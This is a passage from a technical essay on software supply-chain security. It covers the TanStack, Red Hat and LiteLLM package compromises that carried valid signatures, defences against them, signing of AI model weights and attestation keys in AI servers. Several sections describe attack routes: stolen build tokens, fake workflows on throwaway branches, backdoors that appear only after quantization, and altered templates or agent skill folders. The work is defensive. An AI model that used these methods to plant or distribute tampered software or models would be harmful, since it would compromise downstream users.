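Trusted publishing requires a release workflow to have permission to request identity tokens. The attacker's code took a token from the job's memory and used it to upload packages directly to npm. The tests had failed, so TanStack's own publishing step never ran. Meanwhile, a second accepted change had started another release run with the same cache, and that run published the other half of the malicious versions.

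OSV's vulnerability record, *Malware in @tanstack/\* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026), rates the attack's severity at 9.6 out of 10. It confirms that the attacker published under TanStack's real identity without modifying the release workflow.

### Half an hour to discovery

TanStack had no alerts for its own releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. At about 19:50, a researcher with the username carlini posted a technical analysis on the project's GitHub page. This was nearly 30 minutes after the first batch was published and 24 after the second, according to the timeline in TanStack's postmortem, although the postmortem also gives the delay as about 20 minutes.

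It also credits two different discoverers, carlini in the timeline and Ashish Kurmi of the security company StepSecurity in the summary. Kurmi attributes the discovery to StepSecurity's automated package scanner. A third company, Socket, phoned TanStack shortly afterwards to confirm the attack, so several people may have found it independently.

The first public report listed 14 of the 42 packages. By about 21:00 the maintainers had checked all 295 TanStack packages, and by 21:30 they had worked out the attack route and cleared every cache. They couldn't delete most of the malicious versions, because npm doesn't let a publisher remove a version that other packages depend on. They had to ask npm to remove them, so the files stayed available for hours longer.

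TanStack considers itself lucky that the attacker's code broke the tests, because the failed runs made the attack easier to notice. A more careful attacker could have gone undetected for hours longer.

### What the signatures truthfully stated

The provenance statements correctly listed TanStack's repository, its release workflow, its main branch and GitHub's build service, but it was a mistake to infer that the packages contained only what TanStack's source code would produce. Kurmi compared a malicious version of one package with a clean version and found that the malicious version had 23 extra files and was 3.7 times as large when unpacked. The malware was in a 2.3-megabyte file that the normal build would have left out.

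PyPI's *Security model and considerations* describes a valid signature as proof that the signer had access to an identity while the package was built. The signatures on the malicious TanStack packages were correct in this sense, because the attacker had access to TanStack's identity for a few minutes.

Some security companies also overstated the technical guarantee. Kurmi said the packages had "Build Level 3" provenance, as did Cardiet (2026) in *Shai-Hulud Part 2*. SLSA (2026), the project that defines these levels, replied that npm's provenance statements reach only Level 2. At that level, a hosted service runs the build and authenticates the statement, which stops an impostor from claiming that a package came from someone else's repository. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from influencing one another or reaching the signing credentials, and the TanStack attacker exploited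 the lack of both protections.

The malicious versions also passed pnpm's rule against releases with weaker evidence of origin than earlier ones, because their valid statements gave them the same evidence as the genuine versions.

### Who created the single-use key

Accounts differ on how the attacker obtained the signatures. TanStack's postmortem covers the uploads but not the signing. Kurmi attributes the provenance statements to npm's signing infrastructure in one passage, but in another says the malware used the stolen token to obtain a Sigstore certificate from Fulcio and then wrote the statements. Cardiet also reports that the malware requested the certificate, but relies partly on StepSecurity's research. According to SLSA, the attacker presented the token to Fulcio and signed through npm's trusted publishing system.

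The attacker's code almost certainly created the key pair, because it presented the identity token to Fulcio. In Sigstore's procedure, whoever presents that token also supplies the public key for the certificate, as PyPI explains. The code may have used npm's standard publishing software to create the keys, which would explain why some accounts credit npm.

The key therefore never belonged to TanStack. Destroying it after signing would not have protected anyone, because the attacker already had the signatures. Document binding wouldn't have helped either, because the attacker could have requested a certificate containing the malicious file's hash.

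### What a short-lived token prevents

If a publisher keeps no signing key, attackers must target whatever can request a signature. At TanStack this was the release workflow, and any code running inside it could use its identity. Cardiet notes that GitHub, Sigstore and npm each recorded a correct authentication. A long-lived key in a hardware module would have had the same weakness.

The short-lived token limited the attacker because it expired within minutes and couldn't be saved to sign more packages in June. The malicious code also had to wait for a genuine release to start, and TanStack closed this route by clearing its caches. But a few minutes were enough for 84 releases, because software can request signatures far faster than people can review them.

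The malware also used stored credentials to spread. Kurmi found that it searched for npm tokens that could publish without a second login factor and used them to infect the token owner's other packages. It could not spread this way through a maintainer who had no such token, but it could also misuse the identity of a build workflow.

Kurmi attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP. According to Cardiet, the group published the malware's source code on 13 May, which made the attack easier for others to repeat. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions of another package in August, all with valid provenance. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reports another case in September.

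### Red Hat's throwaway branches

On 1 June 2026 an attacker used a maintainer's account to publish malicious versions of more than 30 packages from the software company Red Hat. BoostSecurity could not confirm how the attacker got into the account (*Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, 2026), but the leading theory is that malware on the maintainer's computer stole a login.

Red Hat required a review before anyone could change its main branch. The attacker got around this by creating temporary branches, each containing a fake release workflow with the same filename as the real one. BoostSecurity recovered details of nine of these branches, which each existed for 1 to 73 seconds.

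npm accepted the packages because trusted publishing checks the repository and the workflow's filename, but not the branch. A project can restrict the branch through an optional setting, which Red Hat apparently hadn't used. PyPI's trusted publishing works the same way.

The provenance statements were again accurate and even named the temporary branches. Nothing in the publishing process checked whether those were release branches. npm has removed the packages, but Sigstore's public log still contains their entries.

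The TanStack attacker had to wait for a genuine release, but the Red Hat attacker had a working login and could start a new signing session at any time. They did so in bursts over about nine and a half hours. Trusted publishing had removed the stored npm password, but an attacker could publish with a stolen GitHub login instead.

### An unrevoked key at LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source tool widely used by AI developers. In May, the project accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The project removed the file but didn't revoke the key.

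In October an attacker used that key to obtain an access token that controlled all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories, and then distributed a malicious version of LiteLLM to its users. The package was on PyPI for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to the security company Wiz. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to.

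The exposed key led to a token that gave control of the source code, but it was not itself a signing key. Single-use signing keys would probably have made little difference, because someone who controls a repository can usually change its release workflow and make it request a signature. Revoking the exposed key in May would have closed this route.

### Five defences against the three attacks

Some of the proposed defences would have prevented the malicious releases, while others would have revealed them or protected only some users:

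| Defence | TanStack | Red Hat | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated builds and signing | Stops the attack | Doesn't stop it | Probably doesn't stop it |
| Protected release branches | Doesn't stop it | Stops this route | May not stop it |
| Approval by two people | Stops it if an approver notices | Stops it if an approver notices | Stops it if PyPI enforces the approval and an approver notices |
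| One-day delay before installation | Protects users who wait | Protects users who wait | Protects users who wait |
| Log monitoring | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it only if the release is signed |

Meeting SLSA Level 3 would have blocked the TanStack attack at two points. The pull request's job couldn't have altered the release workflow's cache, and code inside the build couldn't have reached the signing credentials.

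Moving only the signing to a separate job would have been weaker protection, because the attacker's code could still have altered the package during the build, and the signing job would have signed the result. The tests failed on 11 May, which would have prevented the signing, but the altered package would still have been signed if the attacker's code had passed the tests.

On GitHub, a project can reach Level 3 by using a shared workflow instead of writing its own. This protects the signing identity from the project's build, but makes whoever controls the shared workflow a more valuable target. A shared workflow wouldn't have stopped the Red Hat attacker, who used their own, unless npm or users' software had rejected packages that the shared workflow hadn't built.

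TanStack made narrower changes. heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that only core maintainers can now change its workflows and that the project replaced its cache setup with a more restrictive one.

### Branch rules and a second approver

A project can restrict publishing to a protected branch by naming a GitHub "environment" in its npm settings. npm checks that the workflow used this environment, and GitHub lets only approved branches use it. With this rule in place, the Red Hat attacker would have needed to get a malicious change through review. The rule would not have stopped the TanStack attack, because TanStack's workflow already ran from the main branch. At LiteLLM, an attacker with control of every repository might have been able to change the rule.

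Users' software can also check the branch named in the provenance statement. A list of permitted branches and tag formats should avoid most of the false alarms that Santos-Grueiro found with a simpler rule.

npm now offers staged publishing, which holds a release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. BoostSecurity believes this would have stopped Red Hat's automated releases. It's weaker if the attacker controls the maintainer's computer and can capture the second factor as well, a possibility that BoostSecurity couldn't rule out. Requiring approval from two different people would force the attacker to compromise or deceive both. Projects with only one maintainer can't do this.

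Approvers also have to examine what they approve. TanStack's maintainers had just accepted two changes that triggered releases, so a request to approve new versions might not have surprised them. The failed tests and the much larger packages should have made them suspicious, but a more careful attacker could have avoided both. For LiteLLM, the approval would have had to happen outside GitHub, for example at PyPI, because the attacker already controlled the repositories.

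### Delays and monitoring

Some package managers let users refuse any version less than a day old. Patch Day Alert's *The malware was signed. The signature was real. The package was poison* points out that this setting would have covered TanStack's whole six-minute publication window. The length of time that malicious versions stay available matters more. It was about two hours at LiteLLM and under a day for the Red Hat versions that BoostSecurity tracked.

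A one-day delay doesn't stop the attacker from publishing. It protects only users who have turned it on, and only if someone finds the malware within that day. Security companies scan new packages automatically, so malware can be found without other users getting infected first. Urgent security fixes also arrive a day late unless the user makes an exception.

TanStack's malicious releases carried the expected identity, so monitoring the log only for unfamiliar identities would have missed them. SLSA suggests an alert whenever a failed workflow run publishes a package. Both TanStack runs failed, so this alert would have revealed the attack within minutes.

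Even an instant alert would have come too late for the first batch, because the first run reported its failure eight seconds after npm received the packages. The second batch followed about five and a half minutes later, so a system that automatically suspended publishing might have blocked it.

SLSA also recommends independent rebuilding, in which another organisation builds the package from the same source on its own machines. If the build normally gives identical results, comparing the two builds would have exposed the malware in TanStack's packages. This might not catch a malicious change to the source code, because both builds would contain it.

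A much simpler check, an alert for any signature from an unfamiliar branch, would have given Red Hat more than three hours to block the later malicious releases. The first temporary branch appeared at 10:53 UTC, and the malicious releases continued until about 14:24.

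## Signing released model weights

AI developers can sign model weights with single-use keys, much as TanStack signed its packages, and can check each release more carefully because they publish far fewer. Software for signing models already exists, and NVIDIA signs models in its public catalogue, although apparently with a conventional key. The harder problems arise after signing. People who run models on their own computers typically use compressed copies that the developer's signature doesn't cover, and a developer that discovers a flaw in a signed model has no standard way to withdraw it.

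### One signature for a whole model

A model usually consists of many files, including the weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process. In June 2025 OpenSSF published a common format for signing them together, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The signer hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model's own files don't change. To check the model, a user verifies the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

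*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains why signing a manifest of file hashes is better than signing each file separately. With separate signatures, users would have to fetch and check many signatures, and could end up with files that don't belong together. With a manifest, a computer can hash several files at once, and a user who needs only some of the files can check only those. For extremely large files, the signer can hash portions separately.

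Signers can use a bare key pair if they have a trustworthy way to give users the public key. They can also use a certificate, either self-signed or issued by their company's own CA, or Sigstore with a single-use key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this last method as the default. Red Hat's *rh model signing*, a preview version of the same tool, also supports keys kept in hardware. A user who knows only that a developer signs models in the OpenSSF format therefore can't tell whether the developer still has a signing key that someone could steal.

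### The key behind NVIDIA's catalogue

NVIDIA has signed its models in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes NGC as the first major model hub to offer model signing and says that the signatures cover all NVIDIA-published models there. But an NVIDIA security white paper says only that the company has started signing and aims for complete coverage eventually. Users can look for a "Signed" badge on a model's page.

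NVIDIA seems to use Sigstore's file format and tools with a conventional signing key, not Sigstore's single-use keys, even though its signature files end in ".sigstore". To check a signature made with a single-use key, a user has to specify the signer's identity and login provider. NVIDIA's instructions include neither. Users download an NVIDIA certificate and check the signature against that.

The company doesn't explain where it stores this key or how long the key stays in use. The checking tool accepts a chain of certificates, so the downloadable certificate might belong to an internal CA that certifies a new key for each release. In that case the CA's key would be the long-lived secret.

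Users get the certificate from the same online service as the models. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, and a new user's check would still succeed. A user who had saved NVIDIA's certificate earlier would notice the change.

### Signing and checking at model hubs

Model hubs, the websites where developers share models, could make signing much easier. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, a hub owned by Google. When a developer uploaded a model, Kaggle obtained a short-lived Sigstore certificate in the developer's name, signed the model and recorded the signature in the public log. Users could see the model's status on the site or check the signature themselves.

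OpenSSF recommends that model hubs become login providers for signing. This is convenient, but it gives the hub the power to sign for all its users. Someone who took over a hub could alter a model and sign it again under the developer's identity. The log would record the new signature, but the developer would have to notice it. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a compromised hub altering a model is true only if the developer signs the model before uploading it and users know which identity to expect.

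CoSAI recommends signing the weights as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter them before publication. The developer can then sign them again at publication to confirm that it meant to release them. Google (2025) recommends signing during training and checking the signature at every later step, including before anyone uses the model to train another one.

### Few servers check automatically

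NIM, NVIDIA's software for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with stored checksums. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that users have to check the signature separately and manually. The user has to work out which model version NIM is using, download that version and its signature, and run the OpenSSF tool. This checks the new download, not the copy NIM is running, so the user also has to make sure the two are the same.

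Kliukovkin's proposal to make KServe check signatures was still under review in 2026. In its strict mode, the server would refuse to start if the signature was missing or the checking program crashed. Otherwise an attacker who controlled the storage could avoid the check by deleting the signature. The server should hash the files while it downloads them, because hashing a 140-gigabyte model after the download made delivery 53% slower, adding about 20 minutes.

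The proposed check would happen only once, before the model starts. Someone with access to the server could change the files afterwards. If the model program crashed and restarted automatically, it would load the changed files without another check.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on for Kubernetes, a system for managing clusters of servers. The add-on stops a program from starting if the program's model fails the signature check. It was still an early test version, and it checks only programs that the operator has labelled, so a model runs unchecked if the operator forgets the label.

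*Sentry* argues for checking models before every use, partly because insiders can sabotage them, as an intern did at ByteDance. To make this practical, it hashes the weights on the graphics processors that will run the model. Its best method was usually 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor, depending on the model and hash function.

### Signing a 1 TB model

Suppose a developer wants to sign its 1 TB model with Sigstore. A computer that reads and hashes 2 GB a second needs 500 seconds to hash the model. If the developer obtained the ten-minute certificate before hashing, it would have only 100 seconds left to sign the manifest and log the signature. At 1.6 GB a second, hashing would take 625 seconds, and the certificate would expire before it finished.

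Many computers are slower than that. In *Sentry*'s tests, an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash a model with 1.6 billion parameters. If each parameter takes four bytes, hashing a 1 TB file at that speed would take over an hour, though hashing several files at once would help.

The developer can avoid the problem by hashing first, because hashing doesn't require a key. If the model consists of 200 files, the manifest is only around 30 KB, and signing it takes a fraction of a second. The release could work like this:

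1. The developer stops all changes to the release files and hashes them on two separate computers.
2. Two employees check that the manifests match each other and the hashes recorded when the model passed its final tests.
3. A separate signing computer receives the manifest and creates a key pair in memory.
4. An authorised employee logs in, and Sigstore issues a certificate.
5. The signing computer signs the manifest, records the signature in the public log and erases the key.
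6. Another computer downloads the published files and checks them before the developer announces the release.

The third to fifth steps can take well under a minute, so the signing key exists only briefly instead of sitting in memory for more than eight minutes while the computer hashes the weights. The employee should also log in after the hashing, because the identity token is short-lived too. Red Hat's tool has separate components for producing the manifest and signing it, and a command that calculates the model's overall hash without signing anything.

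The signing computer never has to handle the weights, so it doesn't need training software or the hundreds of outside components such software often uses. This would block the route the TanStack attacker used, but an attacker could still steal the employee's login or alter the weights before the final tests.

A developer with 20 public releases a year could do all this in 40 hours of staff time, if two people spent an hour on each release. A document-signing service couldn't spend that much time on every lease. Manual checks are practical only for public releases, so a developer that also signs every intermediate version during training, as CoSAI's advice implies, has to automate those signatures.

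### The same release with a one-time certificate

With a one-time certificate, the developer has to compute the manifest's hash before requesting the certificate, because the CA puts that hash in it. The rest of the procedure is the same as with Sigstore.

The main advantage is protection against malware that copies the key during signing. The table compares the two methods with a conventional key:

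| | Conventional key | Sigstore | One-time certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash the weights before obtaining the certificate? | Not necessary | Advisable | Required |
| What a thief can sign with a copied key | Any model, until the developer revokes the certificate | Any model, for up to ten minutes | Only the same manifest, if users' software compares the hashes |
| Secrets that remain after the release | The signing key | The developer's login and Sigstore's own keys | The developer's login and the CA's key |

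The OpenSSF format doesn't list one-time certificates among its signing methods. To use them, a developer would probably have to run its own certificate authority and give users software that checks the document binding.

A model developer's certificate authority (CA) might issue only 20 certificates a year, far fewer than a CA for documents, so the developer could keep the CA's key offline in a safe and take it out for each release. The developer could then sign the manifest directly with that key. Adding a single-use key would improve security very little, because anyone who could use the CA's key could already sign any model.

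### Copies that the signature doesn't cover

A signature stops matching if anyone changes even one weight, including for a good reason. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model by training it further on medical text. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that fine-tuning may change only some of the weights, so the hospital should be able to rehash only those parts. The hospital still has to sign the new manifest itself.

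Some organisations leave the original weights unchanged and add an adapter, a small file of extra weights. The developer's signature on the original remains valid, but it doesn't cover the adapter, which may greatly change how the model behaves.

The most common change to released weights is probably quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Someone other than the developer usually does this, so users can't use the developer's signature on the original to check whether the quantized copy is faithful.

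In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) investigated whether an outsider could check such copies by repeating the conversion. In August 2026, they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. Two contained no model weights, and none of the other 198 recorded all the information needed to repeat the conversion. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were obtainable, and only the details of the conversion software were missing. GGUF has no field for these details, although 19 model descriptions named the software version.

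Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. With only the published information, they got an exact match for one. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of the eight matched on a computer with an x86 processor, the type in most PCs.

The two missing settings were the precision used for each part of the model and whether the conversion program could combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation. The combined operation rounds once instead of twice, which can change the stored weights. The eighth file came from an older version of the software that adapts to the processor of the computer it was built on, and Liu and Tsai couldn't find the right combination.

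The result of zero out of 198 therefore reflects poor records, and many of the files may well be reproducible. But all four repositories in the trial came from one publisher, which shares more information than most, so other publishers' files might be harder to match.

Before compressing a model, a publisher may run it on sample text, called calibration data, to measure which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai repeated this measurement for one model with the same text and got slightly different values, which changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. A publisher therefore has to share the measurements as well as the text.

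### Why a signature on the compressed copy isn't enough

The person who compresses a model can sign the result, but the signature shows only who made it. A dishonest publisher could add a backdoor before signing the file. To rule this out, someone has to repeat the compression from the original weights and get the same hash.

Accepting small differences would make the check much weaker. Liu and Tsai found that an attacker could make scattered changes to as many as about 0.2% of the weights and hide them among the normal differences between computers. Their statistical test did not detect a targeted change to one part of the model. Turning off the combined operation is a better solution. It made the results identical on both types of computer they tested and worsened a standard measure of the model's predictions by only 0.06%, which could have been chance.

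Reproducing a quantized file exactly doesn't protect against malicious original weights. An attacker can design weights that behave normally at full precision and cause harm only after quantization, and anyone who repeats the conversion will get the same harmful file.

The simplest solution is for the developer to produce the most popular compressed versions itself and sign them at the same time as the original. Halving the bits per weight would reduce the 1 TB model to about 500 GB, which would take another 250 seconds to hash. Liu and Tsai suggest that anyone else who publishes a compressed version sign a list of everything that went into the conversion, including the hash of the original weights. Others could then repeat the conversion and compare the results.

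### Templates and configuration

A model's behaviour also depends on files that contain no weights. A chat template formats the conversation into the text the model receives, and other code may edit the answer before the user sees it. If the developer signs only the weights, an attacker can change these files without invalidating the signature.

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested this by altering one of a model's settings files and the code around the model. The altered code added a harmless notice to the model's answers. Across the five models in the main test, the attack succeeded 91% to 100% of the time without any defence, and still succeeded 75% to 82% of the time when the signature covered the weights but not the altered files.

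The drop is puzzling, because a signature shouldn't affect files it doesn't cover. Arif and colleagues attribute the failures to how the tests displayed, processed and filtered the answers, so the figures aren't evidence that signing the weights alone stops a fifth of such attacks. If the signature also covers the code and settings, any change to them makes the check fail.

The OpenSSF format can cover everything in a model's folder, but the code that edits the model's answers often belongs to a separate application. The company that makes the application then has to sign that code too.

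Users also have to decide whether to accept files added after signing. NVIDIA uses the OpenSSF format to sign agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents. By default, verification fails if the folder contains an unsigned file. The tool has an option to ignore unsigned files, but NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* advises against using it for production releases without a documented reason. With that option on, an attacker could add a malicious script without changing the signed files, and verification would still pass.

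### Recalling a signed model

A signed lease should stay valid for decades, but the developer of a signed model may later want servers to stop loading it.

Suppose a developer releases version 3 of a model, finds that users can easily get around its safety training, and replaces it with version 3.1. The signature on version 3 is still valid. Kliukovkin points out that an attacker who controls the storage could therefore deliver version 3 in place of 3.1, or a different model the same developer signed.

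Neither Sigstore nor a one-time certificate prevents this, because the old signature stays valid with both. With a conventional key, the developer could revoke the certificate, but this might also invalidate the signatures on its other models.

The server's operator can specify the hash of the model it wants, which stops an attacker from substituting another version. But if the operator specified version 3 before the developer discovered the flaw, the server will keep accepting that version until someone tells the operator about the recall.

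Developers can announce a recall through The Update Framework, which Sigstore uses to distribute its own keys. In simplified form, the developer signs a numbered list of its current models and their hashes. Every day, the developer uses a second key to sign a freshness statement, such as one saying that list 48 is current. Each statement expires the next day. To recall version 3, the developer publishes list 49 without it.

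An attacker can try to hide the recall in two ways. The first is to send the server an old list, but the server stores the highest number it has received and rejects anything lower. The second is to block all new statements, but then the server's latest statement expires, and the server can refuse to load the model or alert the operator. With daily statements, an attacker can hide the recall for about a day at most.

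The key for these statements can't be single-use, because the developer has to sign with it every day, even if nothing has changed. A developer with perhaps 20 releases a year would sign 365 statements. The developer could create a new key each day, but would have to authenticate it with a long-lived key or login.

Someone who stole this key could keep presenting an outdated list as current, but couldn't add a malicious model to the list. That would require the key that signs the list, which the developer can keep offline between releases or replace with a single-use key and a Sigstore certificate.

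More frequent statements would make recalls faster but cause trouble during outages. If statements expired every hour and the signing service was down for two hours, servers that followed the rules strictly couldn't start any of the developer's models.

Kliukovkin lists freshness as an open question in the KServe proposal. A check at startup also wouldn't affect a server that had already been running version 3 for months.

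Recall is even less effective for models that anyone can download. Users can turn off the check and keep their copy. Compressed and fine-tuned versions have their own hashes, so removing version 3 from the developer's list won't affect them. CoSAI recommends that signers of derived models record which model they started from, which would at least help people find the affected versions.

### What a valid signature can't show

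Google's recommendation to sign during training relies on an uncompromised training system, since the signature on a poisoned model still verifies. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, include poisoned data and vulnerable training software among the risks to openly available models. They suggest that developers also use Sigstore to prove properties of their datasets. Signing the hash of each dataset wouldn't reveal poisoned data, but if someone later found it in one of the datasets, the developer could identify the models trained on that dataset.

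A signature also doesn't show that a model is accurate, fair or safe. CoSAI suggests adding signed claims, such as a model's score on a test. The signature would show who made the claim and that nobody had changed it since, but the score could still be wrong. An independent tester could sign its own results, which would help users who trust the tester more than the developer. For agent skills, NVIDIA recommends scanning and reviewing the whole folder before signing it.

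CoSAI also presents signing as a way for developers to assert ownership of their models. Signing makes it harder to publish a fake in the developer's name, but someone who copies the weights can delete the signature file and publish them under another name. If the developer logged its signature with Sigstore, it can show that it signed exactly the same files earlier. This no longer works if the thief changes one weight in each file, because none of the hashes will match the developer's manifest.

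## Attestation keys in AI servers

A signature on a model's weights shows that the weights are genuine, but not what else the server is running or who can read its memory. Processors supply evidence about this by signing reports with their attestation keys, which is called remote attestation. These keys can't be single-use, because every request needs a new report. Engineers can replace some of the keys, but each chip also contains a secret that lasts as long as the chip. In 2025 researchers copied an attestation key with equipment costing less than $1,000, and in 2026 another team obtained a false report without copying any key.

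### From a random number to a signed report

Suppose a developer rents a server with an NVIDIA H100, an accelerator (a processor for AI calculations), and wants to check it before sending a model there. NVIDIA has published few technical details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the process from its software, its patents and their own experiments. *EnclaveX* (2026) also describes the exchange with the verifier, the program that does the checking:

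1. The verifier sends the accelerator a fresh random number.
2. The accelerator puts this number in a report, along with hashes of its firmware and settings, known as measurements.
3. The accelerator signs the report with its attestation key.
4. The verifier checks the five certificates that link this key to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a hacked driver could supply a false one.
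5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with a signed list of the values NVIDIA expects.

The random number stops the server's operator from reusing an old report. Without it, the operator could save Monday's report, install spying software on Tuesday and show the developer Monday's report on Wednesday. The number also prevents anyone from signing reports in advance.

Matching measurements identify the software but, like a signature, don't show that it is safe. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) points out that a program with a back door still gets a valid report. The developer therefore has to know which measurements belong to trustworthy programs.

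An H100 can protect a model only together with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, so the developer needs a report from that processor too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's newer Blackwell accelerators release their session keys only after these checks succeed. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that puts the accelerator's report inside the Intel processor's report, so that one signature covers both. The developer may then give the server the key that decrypts the weights.

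### Certified once, used constantly

Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The makers arrange their keys differently:

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key that the maker certifies | Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) | Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) | Device identity key |
| Key that signs reports | A separate attestation key with a certificate from the PCK | The VCEK itself | A separate attestation key with a certificate from the device identity key |
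| When the certified key changes | With security updates | With security updates | Never |

On an AMD server, AMD signs one certificate for each version of the attestation key, the VCEK. The VCEK then signs every report until the next security update, so "signed once" refers only to the key's certification and does not mean that the key is single-use.

Creating a new key for every report would have the same drawback as creating one for every Microsoft login token. The device identity key would have to certify each new key, so the identity key would sign as often as the attestation key does now. If NVIDIA certified the new keys instead, the chip would have to prove with each request that it was genuine, which would require a long-lived secret.

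Separate keys still have an advantage because the H100's device identity key only has to certify an attestation key when the accelerator starts, and doesn't have to be used in the constant exchange with verifiers. According to Gu and colleagues, only one small security processor inside the accelerator can use the identity key.

### A key that returns after every restart

Many chips don't store an attestation key permanently. They calculate it at each start with a method called DICE, short for Device Identifier Composition Engine. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), an industry standard, defines the first step, which in simplified form is

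first secret = F(chip secret, hash of the first program)

Here F is a one-way function. The first program can repeat the calculation with a hash of the next program, and each later program can do the same. Each program erases the secret it received before it starts the next one, so a fault in a later program doesn't expose the earlier secrets. If someone replaces the firmware, the calculation gives a different result, so the altered firmware can't get the original attestation key.

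However, the key that disappears from memory when the server shuts down comes back when it restarts, as long as the firmware is unchanged. The H100 also appears to work this way, because it derives its attestation key from a fixed secret and measurements of its firmware. A thief who copied the key could therefore still use it after a restart. To get a new key, the chip would have to add a random number to the calculation each time and certify the resulting public key.

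AMD ties its keys to version numbers instead. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain that the chip hashes its root secret repeatedly, with fewer hashes for newer firmware:

secret for version v = root secret hashed 255 − v times

The value for version 20 is the root secret hashed 235 times, and the value for version 21 is the root secret hashed 234 times. (The real design repeats this for three layers of software and adds a final hash to each.) Someone who steals version 20's value can hash it again to get version 19's, but can't reverse the hash to get version 21's. Each time the chip starts, it locks the root secret and erases the values for newer versions before it runs the updatable firmware.

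A thief who steals a key from AMD's chain can't use it to derive the keys for later versions, whereas forward-secure signatures protect the keys for earlier periods. Protecting later versions suits attestation, because a verifier needs to check what the machine is running now. If a flaw in version 20 exposes its key, AMD can release version 21, and verifiers can refuse anything older.

Using DICE's hashes instead of version numbers would make each key depend on the exact firmware. Shen and Qin note that AMD could then no longer issue several firmware releases under one security version, and servers could no longer produce valid reports for older versions, which AMD deliberately allows.

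### Keys that last for one session

A server can use a new key for each connection without asking the chip's maker for a certificate. It creates a key pair in protected memory and puts a hash of the public key in its attestation report. The developer checks the report, uses that public key to set up an encrypted connection, and knows that only the server holds the matching private key. The report therefore works much like a one-time certificate. The server can erase the private key when the connection ends.

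A thief who copies the attestation key in June can't decrypt connections they recorded in May if the server has erased the session keys for those connections. They can deceive only people who connect from June onward.

The H100 also uses temporary keys to protect data travelling between it and the main processor. Gu and colleagues counted 44, all derived from one shared secret the two sides agree on when the system starts. When the H100 resets, it deletes its session keys and wipes its memory. None of these keys needs a certificate, because the two sides use them to encrypt and authenticate data, not to prove anything to an outsider.

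SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying a connection to an attestation report. None stopped an attacker from redirecting the connection to a compromised machine that the client accepted as the genuine server. The flaw affected Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately, among others. A short-lived session key doesn't protect the connection if the client has accepted the attacker's key.

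### Apple's discarded storage keys

Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, which handle AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, encrypt stored data with random keys that nobody can recover after a restart, according to Edera, a security company. Any data encrypted with those keys then becomes permanently unreadable. DICE, by contrast, would recreate the same key from the same firmware.

The server can discard its storage key at each restart because it doesn't need data from before the restart. Apple keeps the key that identifies each server. If it discarded that key too, it would have to certify a new one before users' devices could trust the server again. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, Mortensen said that a separate chip component, the Secure Enclave, prevents anyone from exporting the identity key, because another machine with a copy could impersonate the server.

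### Certificates for 10,000 accelerators

The number of certificates depends on how often the keys change. As an example, a developer has 10,000 accelerators, restarts each one weekly and opens 1,000 protected connections a day to each. The table shows how many certificates a year it would need if every new key had its own:

| A new key for every | Certificates in the first year | Who could sign them |
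|---|---|---|
| Device | 10,000 | The chip maker, at the factory |
| Restart | 520,000 | Each accelerator, 52 times a year |
| Connection | 3.65 billion | Each accelerator, 365,000 times a year |

The whole fleet shares a few more certificates, such as the maker's root certificate. With per-restart or per-connection keys, the accelerators still need their 10,000 original device certificates, because verifiers have no other reason to trust the new certificates.

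Even 3.65 billion certificates would be manageable. A central CA that signed them all would have to sign about 116 a second, and the timings for one-time document certificates suggest that a single desktop computer could sign thousands a second. It would be easier still for the accelerators to sign their own, since each would sign only one every 86 seconds. In practice, a connection needs only a report containing a hash of its session key, so the developer could avoid these certificates.

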